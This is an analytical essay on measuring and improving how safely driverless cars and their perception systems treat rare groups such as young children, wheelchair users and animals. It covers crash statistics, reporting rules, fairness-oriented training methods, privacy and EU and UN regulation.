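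### The rule of three

Suppose a car harms someone in a share $p$ of its encounters with a group, and that each encounter is independent of the others. The chance of $n$ encounters in a row without harm is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest harm rate that would not make the clean run surprising satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{and so}\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

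For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound on the harm rate after $n$ encounters without harm. After 300 such encounters, the bound is 1 in 100. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 encounters are too few to show that.

Suppose a developer wants to show that its cars injure fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the people they meet from some group. It needs 30,000 encounters with the group without an injury. If the group makes up 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, the cars must pass about 30 million pedestrians. If they injure one person in the group, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the cars must pass about 47 million.

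Cars that meet the permitted rate can easily fail this test. A car with a true injury rate of 1 in 20,000 encounters, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without an injury.

The rule also assumes that the car stays the same. Waymo's September 2025 software release changed how its cars behaved around stopped school buses, so a clean record from that summer was weak evidence of how they would behave in the autumn. A developer who counts encounters from before an update needs some reason to think that the new software treats the group in the same way. Restarting the count at every update would be excessive, though, because most updates presumably change little.

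### What 271 million miles show

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They had seven injury crashes involving pedestrians, 93% fewer than the roughly 93 expected from human drivers.

Waymo's 7 pedestrian injury crashes are so far below the 93 expected of human drivers that chance can't explain the gap. If the human figure is exact, the reduction is probably between 84% and 97%. That figure includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without the correction, it would be about 63, and Waymo's reduction would still be 89%.

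Outside researchers also found a large benefit. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes serious enough that a typical driver would report them to the police. This figure includes crashes in which nobody was hurt, so it does not conflict with Waymo's 82%.

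The results cover ordinary streets rather than freeways, and they compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo also says that its 271 million miles are too few for a meaningful result on deaths alone, so they are certainly too few to compare deaths among wheelchair users.

Waymo does not divide its pedestrian figures by age or disability. The nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica is presumably one of the seven, but we can't tell from the published totals how many of the others were children. Suppose wheelchair users account for one in every hundred pedestrian injury crashes involving human drivers (an invented share). Over Waymo's distance, human drivers would have had about 0.9 such crashes. Even if Waymo had none, by the rule of three its true average could be as high as three, or about 3.2 times the human rate. Waymo would need to drive about 875 million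 miles without one of these crashes just to show that its cars were no worse than human drivers for wheelchair users.

The average could also hide a bad result. If three of the seven injured pedestrians used wheelchairs, Waymo's cars would have injured wheelchair users at about three times the rate of human drivers, and the reduction for pedestrians overall would still be 93%.

Without a driver who might drink, speed or look at a phone, the cars should be safer for nearly everyone. Toddlers and wheelchair users probably benefit too, so it would be wrong to conclude that the cars are probably dangerous to them. But this is an inference from how the cars drive in general, and it is weakest in unusual cases.

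### A fleet that avoids children

Comparing fleets by crashes per mile can mislead when they meet different people. For example, two fleets might each drive 10 million miles. One avoids schools and playgrounds, meets 5,000 children and injures none. The other takes families to school every morning, meets 500,000 children and injures five.

| | Avoids schools | Drives near schools |
|---|---|---|
| Children met | 5,000 | 500,000 |
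| Children injured | 0 | 5 |
| Injuries per million miles | 0 | 0.5 |
| Upper bound on injuries per encounter | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 48,000 |

The first fleet has the better record per mile, but there is far stronger evidence that the second can drive safely near children. Avoiding schools protects children while it lasts, and a company with weak evidence might be right to do it. But the company would be wrong to later use its clean record to argue that its cars are ready to drive near schools.

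Waymo's comparison adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, because the public mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Waymo cites research that crash rates are generally higher late at night. If its cars do more late-night driving than other traffic, the missing adjustment probably makes their overall record look worse than it should. It would make a figure for children look better than it should, because few young children are out late at night.

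Outsiders can't calculate crashes per mile for robotaxi companies other than Waymo. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. The IIHS researchers identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 involving its competitor Zoox, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Without mileage, they could not calculate a crash rate for either company.

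### What crash reports leave out

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires American companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. If an automated car strikes a "vulnerable road user", the company must report the crash within five days of learning of it. The order defines the term as anyone who isn't inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels. This explicitly includes people in wheelchairs, but also motorcyclists and people riding tractors, so the number of reports doesn't show how often cars struck people in any one group.

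NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* lists the 137 data fields in use before June 2025. One field recorded what the car hit, with options including pedestrian, cyclist, other non-motorist and animal. No field recorded a person's age or disability, or an animal's species. NHTSA now requires companies to fill in fewer fields.

A company may mention a child or a wheelchair in its written account of a crash, but it can ask NHTSA to keep that account confidential. Researchers also have to read the accounts one by one, which the IIHS paper *Rise of the machines* calls "unsustainable" as fleets grow.

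The reports cover animals even less. Under the order, the events that require a report within five days include a death, a person being taken to hospital and an airbag deploying, but not an injury to an animal. Other crashes must be reported only if they damage property. If a car killed a squirrel or a stray cat without being damaged itself, the crash would probably go unreported.

The order also defines a crash as a physical impact, so it apparently excludes a case where a wheelchair user tips over and is hurt while backing away from a robotaxi that never touches her. It also excludes a case where an able-bodied adult jumps clear of the same car, but he isn't injured.

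Members of the public can report incidents that companies don't, but for a time this was very difficult. In late 2023, NHTSA was investigating Cruise after incidents that included a car moving into a crosswalk while two women and two children were crossing. The agency listed the total number of relevant pedestrian incidents as "unknown". 404 Media obtained emails that showed one reason, which it reported in *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians*. NHTSA's online complaint form required the vehicle's identification number, which is usually printed inside the door frame, where a pedestrian who had just jumped out of the way couldn't read it. NHTSA was working on a change at the time, and it now invites anyone who witnesses a safety problem with an automated vehicle to report it online or by telephone.

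Even with better reports on robotaxis, researchers would need a human-driver benchmark for comparison. They could build one for children, because police reports usually give a pedestrian's age. A benchmark for disabled people would be harder to build. One NHTSA survey form, for example, groups wheelchair users with skaters and people inside buildings under "Other Pedestrian", so a benchmark based on that category would mostly describe people who don't use wheelchairs.

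In May 2026, NHTSA asked to renew its crash reporting for three years. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) estimates that the reports will take companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the earlier order. Some of the cuts are sensible, such as ending duplicate reports of the same crash. But adding boxes for a pedestrian's approximate age and any visible mobility aid would take companies only seconds per report, and they would fill them in only when a car had hit someone.

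### Replacing the missing encounters

Developers can't wait for 30 million pedestrians before they learn anything about a rare group. They can stage encounters on a test track or in a simulator, or study events that are more common and less serious than injuries.

A staged test saves time by skipping the uneventful encounters. Suppose only one encounter in 1,000 is urgent, meaning that the person will be hurt unless the car reacts quickly. To keep injuries to at most 1 in 10,000 encounters overall, the car can fail in at most one urgent case in ten. By the rule of three, 30 runs with a dummy and no failures would show this, compared with 30,000 encounters on the road without an injury.

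The saving depends on the figure of one in 1,000. If toddlers create an urgent situation in one encounter out of 100, the same 30 runs only show that the car injures fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the car never hurts anyone in an encounter that looked uneventful, and that the staged cases resemble the real ones. A dummy in a wheelchair that rolls smoothly forward provides no evidence about Adam, who pushes his backwards with his feet. (A later section covers official crash-test protocols.)

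Simulation can provide millions of runs, so the number of encounters is no longer the problem. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many fatal human mistakes. But a collection of human crashes leaves out mistakes that only a machine would make, such as predicting that a wheelchair user facing the pavement must be heading towards it. The result also depends on whether the simulated sensors fail in the same places as real ones, and repeating a simulation doesn't correct a wrong assumption in it.

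A company can count how often its cars brake hard for someone or pass too close on real streets, and use these near misses to estimate injuries. The estimate depends on the ratio of near misses to injuries, which may differ a lot between groups. Suppose adults on foot suffer one injury for every 200 near misses, because they usually step back in time. A company that applied this ratio to 20 near misses with wheelchair users would predict 0.1 injuries. If wheelchair users can rarely get out of the way and suffer one injury for every 20 near misses, it should have predicted one.

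Letting the car count its own near misses creates a worse problem. If it fails to detect a child and passes 30 centimetres from her, it logs no near miss, because she was never in its world model. The car would then appear safest around the people it detects least often. To avoid this, someone has to search the raw recordings afterwards, by eye or with slower software that can also use later frames, in which the child is easier to see.

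### What a report by group would contain

That search would also produce the most useful numbers for a public report. Missed detections are much more common than injuries, so a company can measure them with far fewer encounters. The figures below are invented. "Missed" means the car had not detected the person by the time it would have needed to brake. Recognition time runs from when the person becomes visible until the car has a stable detection.

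| Group | Encounters | Missed (95% interval) | Slowest 5% recognised after | Injuries | Upper bound on injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with no visible aid | 1,000,000 | 0.10% (0.09–0.11%) | 0.4 seconds | 2 | 1 in 160,000 |
| Children under six | 4,000 | 0.50% (0.31–0.77%) | 0.9 seconds | 0 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Wheelchair users | 1,000 | 0.20% (0.02–0.72%) | 0.5 seconds | 0 | 1 in 330 |

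This fleet has a problem with young children, since even the low end of the interval for their miss rate is about three times the adult rate. Looking only at injuries could make children seem the safest group. For wheelchair users, the interval is too wide to tell whether there is a problem, so the company should collect or stage more encounters with them before it claims anything.

Recognition time matters because a late detection can be nearly as bad as none. At 25 mph, a car travels 5.6 metres in the extra half-second it takes to recognise the 5% of children who are recognised most slowly. An average would hide this delay, because most children in the sample may be walking in plain view beside a parent.

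The report would also need to state the software version, how much of the driving took place at night or near schools, and how the company chose the recordings it searched. If the company searched only clips in which the car had already detected someone, the reported miss rate would be close to zero however many people the car missed. Separate rows for cats, dogs and deer would be simple to add and more useful than one row for "animal".

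Results can't be reported separately for some groups. A deaf man looks like any other pedestrian on a recording, and a company should not try to guess people's diagnoses from video. Staged tests with volunteers are probably the best substitute for these groups. Very small groups also raise a privacy problem, because a report of one injured wheelchair user in a small city may identify her. Combining results from several cities would usually solve this.

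Waymo could publish part of such a report now. It already lets people download a list of its crashes and the miles driven in each area, and it could add the approximate age of each injured pedestrian where a police report gives it. Counting encounters and misses would take more work, since people would have to check many hours of video. A company that did this alone would publish its failures while its competitors published nothing, which is a good reason to ask every company for the same report.

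## Can better data and training close the gap?

Ordinary training lowers the average loss, so a group that makes up 1% of the examples has little influence on the result. Developers can increase that influence by reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each example from the rare group, or by oversampling, which shows the system those examples more often. The hypothetical detector misses 40% of this rare group and 5% of everyone else. If each member of the rare group counts 99 times as much as anyone else, the two groups have equal influence. Halving the rare group's misses then lowers the weighted average miss rate by 10 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points without reweighting.

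In *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Classes*, Katare, Solans Noguero and colleagues (2024) combined resampling with rotated and flipped images on *nuScenes*. One network's score for overlap with the true objects rose from 71.3% to 75.6%, and another's from 74.9% to 79.2%. These gains are useful but modest, and the researchers concentrated on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Even bicycles have more than eight times as many labels as children.

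Oversampling can't add variety. If the 503 wheelchair labels in *nuScenes* come from a few dozen wheelchairs, repeating them will mostly train the detector to recognize those particular chairs.

Some kinds of reweighting can even harm the group they are meant to help. One common method gives each example the weight

$$w = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{outcome})}{P(\text{group and outcome})}$$

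which pushes the system to predict the outcome equally often in every group. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested it on simulated medical data. In one setting, a minority made up 20% of the population and 13.5% of its members had a condition, compared with 10% of the majority. The overall rate was 10.7%, so each real case in the minority got a weight of about 10.7/13.5, or 0.79. The minority's miss rate rose by six points, which meant about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

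A similar mistake is possible on the road. If children run into the street more often than adults, this method would train a predictor to understate the difference. Weights based only on a group's size avoid this particular fault.

### Training for the worst group

With reweighting, developers have to choose the weights in advance. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts them during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used it to minimise the largest group loss instead of the average:

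$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's internal settings and $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. Each group has a weight $q_g$, and the weights add up to one. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), which applies the method to medical scans, writes the update as

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'} \, e^{\eta L_{g'}}}$$

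where $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. A group with a high loss gains weight. The network then changes its settings to reduce the weighted loss, and the two steps repeat.

The invented detector starts with equal weights and $\eta = 1$. The scan paper uses 0.01, so its weights move far more slowly. In this example, training changes the losses as follows.

| Round | Rare group's loss | Everyone else's loss | Rare group's new weight |
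|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 65% |

In the first round, the rare group's weight is $e^{0.40}/(e^{0.40}+e^{0.05})$, or 59%. By the fourth round, the losses are equal, so the weights stop changing.

Among a million pedestrians, 10,000 of them from the rare group, the detector now misses 3,200 fewer people from the rare group but 29,700 more from the majority. This reduces total harm only if missing someone in the rare group is more than nine times as bad as missing someone in the majority. Minimising the largest loss ignores group size, so a developer who cares about total harm should not rely on it alone.

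The downside of closing the gap depends on how much improving results for one group worsens them for another. Sagawa and colleagues tested three tasks. In one, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the type of bird, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The table gives accuracy for the worst-performing group, with average accuracy in brackets.

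| Task | Ordinary training | Fixed weights by group size | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| Hair colour | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| Whether two sentences agree | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Group DRO raised accuracy for the worst group in every task, but average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Fixed weights achieved most of the gain in the two image tasks but failed on the sentences, where training seems to have put too much emphasis on the rare group's examples.

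### Thirteen wheelchairs are easy to memorise

Group DRO doesn't work well by itself in a large network, because the network can memorise its training examples. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues' image networks classified nearly every training picture correctly in every group, so the training losses were all close to zero and the method had almost no difference between groups to correct. On new pictures in the hair-colour task, the worst group's accuracy was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training.

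The researchers fixed this by stopping training early, or by penalising large internal settings so that the network could not fit every training example. They also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant they chose by testing. This gives more weight to small groups, whose low training losses are less reliable. In the bird task, this adjustment raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

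To apply this correction to driving data, the developer would have to count individuals rather than labels. Treating 503 wheelchair labels as 503 independent examples gives a correction of $0.045C$. If those labels show only 13 different wheelchairs, the lowest number possible, the correction should be closer to $0.28C$, about six times as large.

Nguyen (2022) points out in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* that Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example. It therefore can't give more weight to children if the dataset labels them only as "pedestrian". Researchers still use the method where groups are available. For example, *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar update to give more weight to the kinds of prompt on which a language model does worst.

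### Finding a group without naming it

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, found a way to protect groups that nobody has labelled. Their method concentrates on examples with high losses, whoever they belong to. In its simplest form, it minimises the average of

$$\big(\max(0,\ \ell - \tau)\big)^2$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\tau$ is a threshold. Examples below the threshold count for nothing. If the threshold is 0.5, an example with a loss of 1.5 counts 25 times as much as one with a loss of 0.7. With a suitable threshold, this puts a ceiling on the average loss of any group above a chosen size, although the ceiling may be too high to be useful.

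The researchers tested the method on software that suggests the next word. They trained it on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English and paid people to retype tweets with its help. In a simulation based on those people's answers, median satisfaction with the software for African-American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using it rose from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction for Standard American English fell slightly.

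Keeping users matters because those who leave stop supplying data, so the next version serves people like them even worse. Similarly, a wheelchair user who avoids streets full of delivery robots stops appearing in the robots' recordings.

The method's weakness is that errors in the data also produce high losses. It would keep a track like that of Adam, who pushes his wheelchair backwards, but it would also give extra weight to real sensor faults. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether one method could both protect unknown groups and resist bad data.

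A simpler successor trains a model once, collects the examples it got wrong, and trains a second model that gives those examples more weight. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) found that this closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO across four tasks. They still needed group labels for a small set of examples, which they used to choose the settings. That is much less labelling than group DRO needs, and a company could label a few thousand pedestrians by hand.

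Training that focuses on mistakes could backfire if a filter has removed the labels of half-hidden children, because detecting such a child would then count as a mistake.

Other methods infer the groups first. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) estimates groups and then applies group DRO to them. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) warns that inaccurate groups can harm the second stage, and that people could misuse the inferred labels. For example, if a company infers who is disabled in order to serve them better, someone could misuse the resulting list of people it thinks are disabled.

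### Simulated wheelchairs and canes

All these methods change how much existing examples count in training, while a simulator can add new examples. *X-World*, by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, added 28 models of wheelchairs and canes to CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and attached them to its simulated pedestrians. The researchers generated 72,000 images that included 18,803 wheelchair users and 25,575 cane users.

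They also collected 383 real images from public videos, showing 264 people in wheelchairs and 209 cane users, to test whether the simulated people helped a network outline real ones. The table gives average precision out of 100 on real images for a network first trained on a general collection of photographs.

| Further training | Person in a wheelchair | Wheelchair | Cane | Other pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
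| Simulated images | 5.1 | 5.7 | 0.1 | 9.2 |
| Real images | 28.2 | 33.7 | 0.7 | 39.0 |
| Both | 30.3 | 36.1 | 1.8 | 38.5 |

Training on simulated images alone gave very poor results on real ones. Adding simulated images to real ones raised the wheelchair scores by about two points, but canes still went almost undetected. The real images, a few hundred at most, therefore helped far more than the tens of thousands of simulated ones. The comparison probably overstates their advantage slightly, because they came from the same kind of internet video as the test images.

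In the simulator, new wheelchair designs lowered the network's score for people in wheelchairs more than new weather did. The score was 38.0 in new towns, 37.3 when the weather was also new, and 26.0 in new towns with wheelchair designs the network had not seen in training. A developer with a limited budget should probably model more kinds of wheelchair before adding more kinds of weather.

Simulated data has helped with other tasks. *WheelPose* (2024) reports better tracking of wheelchair users' body positions after training on simulated wheelchair users. A standard model had placed one man's shins on his hand and missed a wheelchair dancer completely. In *Synthetic data augmentation for robotic mobility aids* (2024), Hwang, Adhikari and colleagues found that simulated images improved several vision tasks for robots that guide blind people, though the images had limitations compared with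 real ones.

### Can a generator invent behavior it has hardly seen?

Newer simulators generate scenes with a neural network instead of hand-built models. Waymo (2026) describes one based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, that produces matching camera and lidar data. It can create scenes such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, it can do this because of earlier training on a huge and varied set of videos.

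Generated training scenes should work best for rare combinations of familiar things. Suppose one scene in 100 includes a child, one in ten takes place at dusk and one in 20 has a van parked where it could hide someone. If these are independent, one scene in 20,000 has all three. A generator trained on many examples of children, dusk and vans can produce as many of these scenes as a developer wants.

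Unfamiliar behavior is harder to generate. Millions of videos show what an elephant looks like, but very few show someone in a wheelchair pushing themselves backwards across a road. If nearly every wheelchair in the generator's training data rolls forward, it will produce chairs that roll forward. An engineer could request one that moves backwards, but only after thinking of it, and the generator would have little data on how often the rider looks over his shoulder or when he stops. A car trained on thousands of the resulting scenes might predict, with high confidence, movements that no real person makes.

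The hand-built simulator has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues modeled their simulated pedestrians' gaits and cane techniques on common ones. Recordings of volunteers who act out a disability also have this weakness.

Realistic-looking video is therefore weak evidence that a generator has solved the problem. A better test would compare generated movements with recordings of real people who were not in the generator's training data. Developers could then train one detector or predictor with the generated scenes and another without them, and compare their errors on real streets. *X-World* made the second comparison for hand-built scenes and showed that the gain can be small even with a huge number of examples.

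### Would a better general model be enough?

A lower overall miss rate leaves less room for large gaps between groups, but it doesn't remove them, so rare groups may still need special methods. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest overall miss rate and also the smallest gaps between people in different poses and between people with and without hidden body parts. But in the tests described earlier, the same type of detector missed children about five times as often as adults.

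Better general models also can't make up for poor images. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, the detectors often missed people of every kind against dark backgrounds.

More general vision models learn from enormous collections of images, often with text, but they evidently still miss some of the details that matter most to a wheelchair user. A 2026 study tested how well 16 of them, from versions of CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, to recent Qwen models, could predict whether someone with a mobility aid would consider a sidewalk passable. A small detector trained on about 15,000 public reports of sidewalk problems improved the predictions of all 16. One model made for pedestrian navigation mentioned curbs, vehicles and plants in all 50 test scenes, but never a curb ramp or a damaged surface.

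### People with the same cane disagree

The sidewalk study, *Passable for Whom?* (Maia, Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), shows a more basic problem with group labels, which is that people who use the same mobility aid often disagree about which barriers they can get past. It used 8,883 judgments about whether barriers were passable, taken from an earlier survey of 135 people who used canes, walkers, scooters, or manual or powered wheelchairs. At least 80% of the people with the same aid gave the same answer in only 36 of 260 combinations of image and aid.

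For damaged surfaces, narrow sidewalks and objects in the way, between 30% and 60% of people had a personal tendency opposite to their group's. Even perfect labels for "cane user" or "wheelchair user" would therefore leave much of the disagreement unexplained.

Maia and colleagues tried to learn each person's tendencies from a few answers. Their system describes a scene with a general vision model and with ten properties from the sidewalk detector, such as the type and severity of a barrier. It then calculates a passability score:

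$$\text{score} = w_a \cdot x + \delta_p \cdot s$$

Here $x$ is the full description of the scene, $s$ is the list of ten properties, $w_a$ is the set of weights shared by everyone with aid $a$, and $\delta_p$ is how person $p$'s weights differ from those. The system starts with $\delta_p$ at zero and changes it only as far as the person's answers justify. It also adjusts for how readily the person answers "no" or "unsure".

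The researchers measured errors with the Brier score, which is zero for perfect predictions and 0.667 for giving each of the three answers an equal chance. On scenes and people that the group model had not seen, adding eight of a person's own answers lowered the score from 0.550 to 0.479, and adding 20 lowered it to 0.457. Most of the gain from eight answers came from learning how strict the person was. Predictions improved most for people who disagreed most with the others in their group.

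Putting the same eight answers in a vision-language model's prompt worked much worse. Even after correction, it scored 0.562, worse than the researchers' system did without any personal answers.

The system can also label a sidewalk "passable", "blocked" or "depends on you". The researchers set it to wrongly label at most 5% of all scenes "passable" and at most 5% "blocked", averaged over people. Eight answers from a user raised the share of scenes with a definite label from 27% to 42%. But users said they could not pass 13.6% of the scenes labelled "passable". For scooter users the figure was 29%, which is far too high for them to rely on the label. The detector also recognised only two of the six missing curb ramps. The answers were about photographs, and people may judge a real curb differently.

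The researchers suggest using the method to choose a driverless taxi passenger's pick-up and drop-off points, which the passenger would then confirm. That makes sense, because a passenger can answer the eight questions when she sets up her account. A car can't get those answers from a stranger before it reaches a crossing, so it has to plan for a wider range of behavior than any group average describes.

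### The privacy objection

Collecting better data on children and disabled people also means observing them more closely. A recording outside a school can show where a particular girl is at half past eight every morning. A white cane or wheelchair reveals something about a person's health. Blurring Adam's face would not hide his identity if he is the only person in the neighbourhood who travels backwards. Young children cannot give meaningful consent, and nobody can withdraw every copy of a public dataset. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers rarely share this kind of data because of such concerns, and they present simulation as a way to avoid them.

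The privacy objection is stronger against publishing recordings than against labelling ones that a company already has. Cars with cameras record everyone they pass. If a company leaves out the label "child", the child is still in the recording, but the company can't count how often its software missed children. Labels do make recordings searchable, so someone with access could look up every wheelchair user who passed a certain corner. A company could reduce this risk by removing times and places from labelled clips, deleting the clips after a fixed period, and letting outside researchers submit detectors for testing without giving them the images.

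Training methods can also protect privacy, but doing so may conflict with protecting rare groups. Private training usually limits how much one person's data can change the model, while reweighting increases the influence of people from rare groups. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to do both. Personal settings are easier to protect. Maia and colleagues recommend keeping them on the user's own device, because they reveal the person's mobility aid and which barriers she can manage.

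Researchers can also ask people to take part. The survey behind the sidewalk study recruited people through disability organisations over two months and paid them for 25 minutes of their time. The organisers removed 5,239 fraudulent sign-ups and ended up with 190 usable responses. But *X-World*'s results suggest that even a few hundred real images can be worth the effort of collecting them.

Consent alone would not make such a collection representative. People who rarely go out alone are less likely to volunteer, and they may be the ones whose movements a car predicts worst. Disabled people should therefore help decide what researchers record, since they are more likely than engineers to think of someone who travels backwards. They should also help decide who may use the recordings and when to delete them.

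Children need more protection, because a parent's consent is not the child's own and no one should film a child running in front of a moving car. Researchers could instead record children playing in a sports hall, if the parents give permission and the children are willing. They could then keep only the children's body movements and use them in a simulation of a street with traffic.

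## What do present laws and standards require?

A company that could serve a rare group better may not do so unless the law requires it. Laws on automated vehicles can require a manufacturer to consider a group, include it in tests or meet a minimum level of performance for it. They can also forbid a car from treating some people differently from others. The EU has rules of all four kinds, but their measurable requirements fit a pedestrian who moves like a typical adult.

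Recommenders, chatbots and household robots come under other laws, such as the EU's AI Act, Digital Services Act and Machinery Regulation. Britain and the United States have their own vehicle laws. A gap in the EU's vehicle rules is therefore not evidence of a gap in any of these other laws.

### Which vehicle rules are in force?

In the EU, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. For vehicles that need no driver, the authority applies the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which is in force and covers vehicles that work within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. The EU has allowed at most 1,500 of each type of these vehicles to be registered a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since March 2026, adds safety requirements for self-parking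 cars as a step towards lifting that limit for them.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). There are two texts because they fall under separate treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and it was not yet in force in December 2026. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

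The countries in the other treaty, which include the US, established a matching global technical regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The regulation has no direct effect on American roads. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country must take the text through its own national process and may decline to adopt it, but must give a reason.

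The draft global regulation required that a car's driving "shall not cause a collision", but as the law firm Sidley points out in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it set no quantitative performance requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that Japan's representative told the forum both UN drafts relied less on strict pass marks than on a safety case, which is a manufacturer's documented argument that its vehicle is safe. A good safety case could include miss rates for children and wheelchair users. If a poor one relied on an average instead, the authority would have to notice that those rates were missing.

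Germany's Ethics Commission, a panel that included lawyers, engineers, philosophers and car executives, set out 20 non-binding rules in the Federal Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Germany later passed a law to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular service, the aim stated in the Bundesregierung's draft bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*.

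### Duties to consider someone

The EU regulation requires a car to detect and respond to whatever is relevant to its driving. Its open-ended list of examples names wheelchair users separately from pedestrians but does not mention children or animals. Another clause, on avoiding collisions or making them less severe, adds that the vulnerability of the road users involved "should be taken into account". The surrounding clauses use "shall", so this one seems closer to advice than to a duty.

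The regulation does mention children in its part on self-parking cars, which requires special attention to avoiding pedestrians, "in particular" children and prams. It does not define special attention, so an authority would find it hard to fail a manufacturer for giving too little.

Animals appear in an appendix that helps manufacturers work out which situations to plan for. It lists animals standing in the lane, moving into or out of it, and moving along the side of the road. The next table gives examples of how a car should respond to other road users, such as yielding or stopping for a pedestrian, but has no entry for animals. It has none for debris or runaway shopping trolleys either, so the table looks more like an incomplete set of examples than a decision that animals don't matter. Still, a manufacturer that follows the appendix will plan for a deer in the road but find no guidance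 there on whether the car should brake for it.

A manufacturer must also show that its car does not raise the overall level of risk compared with a human-driven vehicle, both for its service as a whole and for each relevant type of traffic situation. It does not have to show this for each group of people, so a car could pass on "pedestrian crossing the road" while being more dangerous than a human driver to pedestrians with walking frames. No one could identify this problem from the car's required records alone, because they include the time, place and software version for each detected collision, but not whom or what the car hit.

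### Is a dog a road user?

In May 2026 Sentient Futures, the group behind AnimalHarmBench, proposed including animals in the UN regulation's definition of "other road user". The experts replied that the draft already treated animals as relevant, since one of its tables lists animal behaviors in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some also asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to discuss the proposal further in Brussels that July, as GlobalAutoRegs reports.

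The definition of "road user" matters because a manufacturer can plan for animals solely to protect people. It could then account for deer, which endanger a car's passengers in a collision, and ignore cats, which usually don't. If animals counted as road users, a duty to protect road users would cover cats too. Such a definition could also include insects, which is a fair objection to the wording, but a minimum size would solve that.

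GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes one of three related proposals for the guidance that will accompany the UN regulations. Under this proposal, "other road user" would include both road users who know the traffic rules and those who cannot be expected to respond predictably, such as children and animals. The safety case would have to address both groups and allow for the less predictable behavior of the second. This comes close to requiring manufacturers to plan for road users that their systems model poorly.

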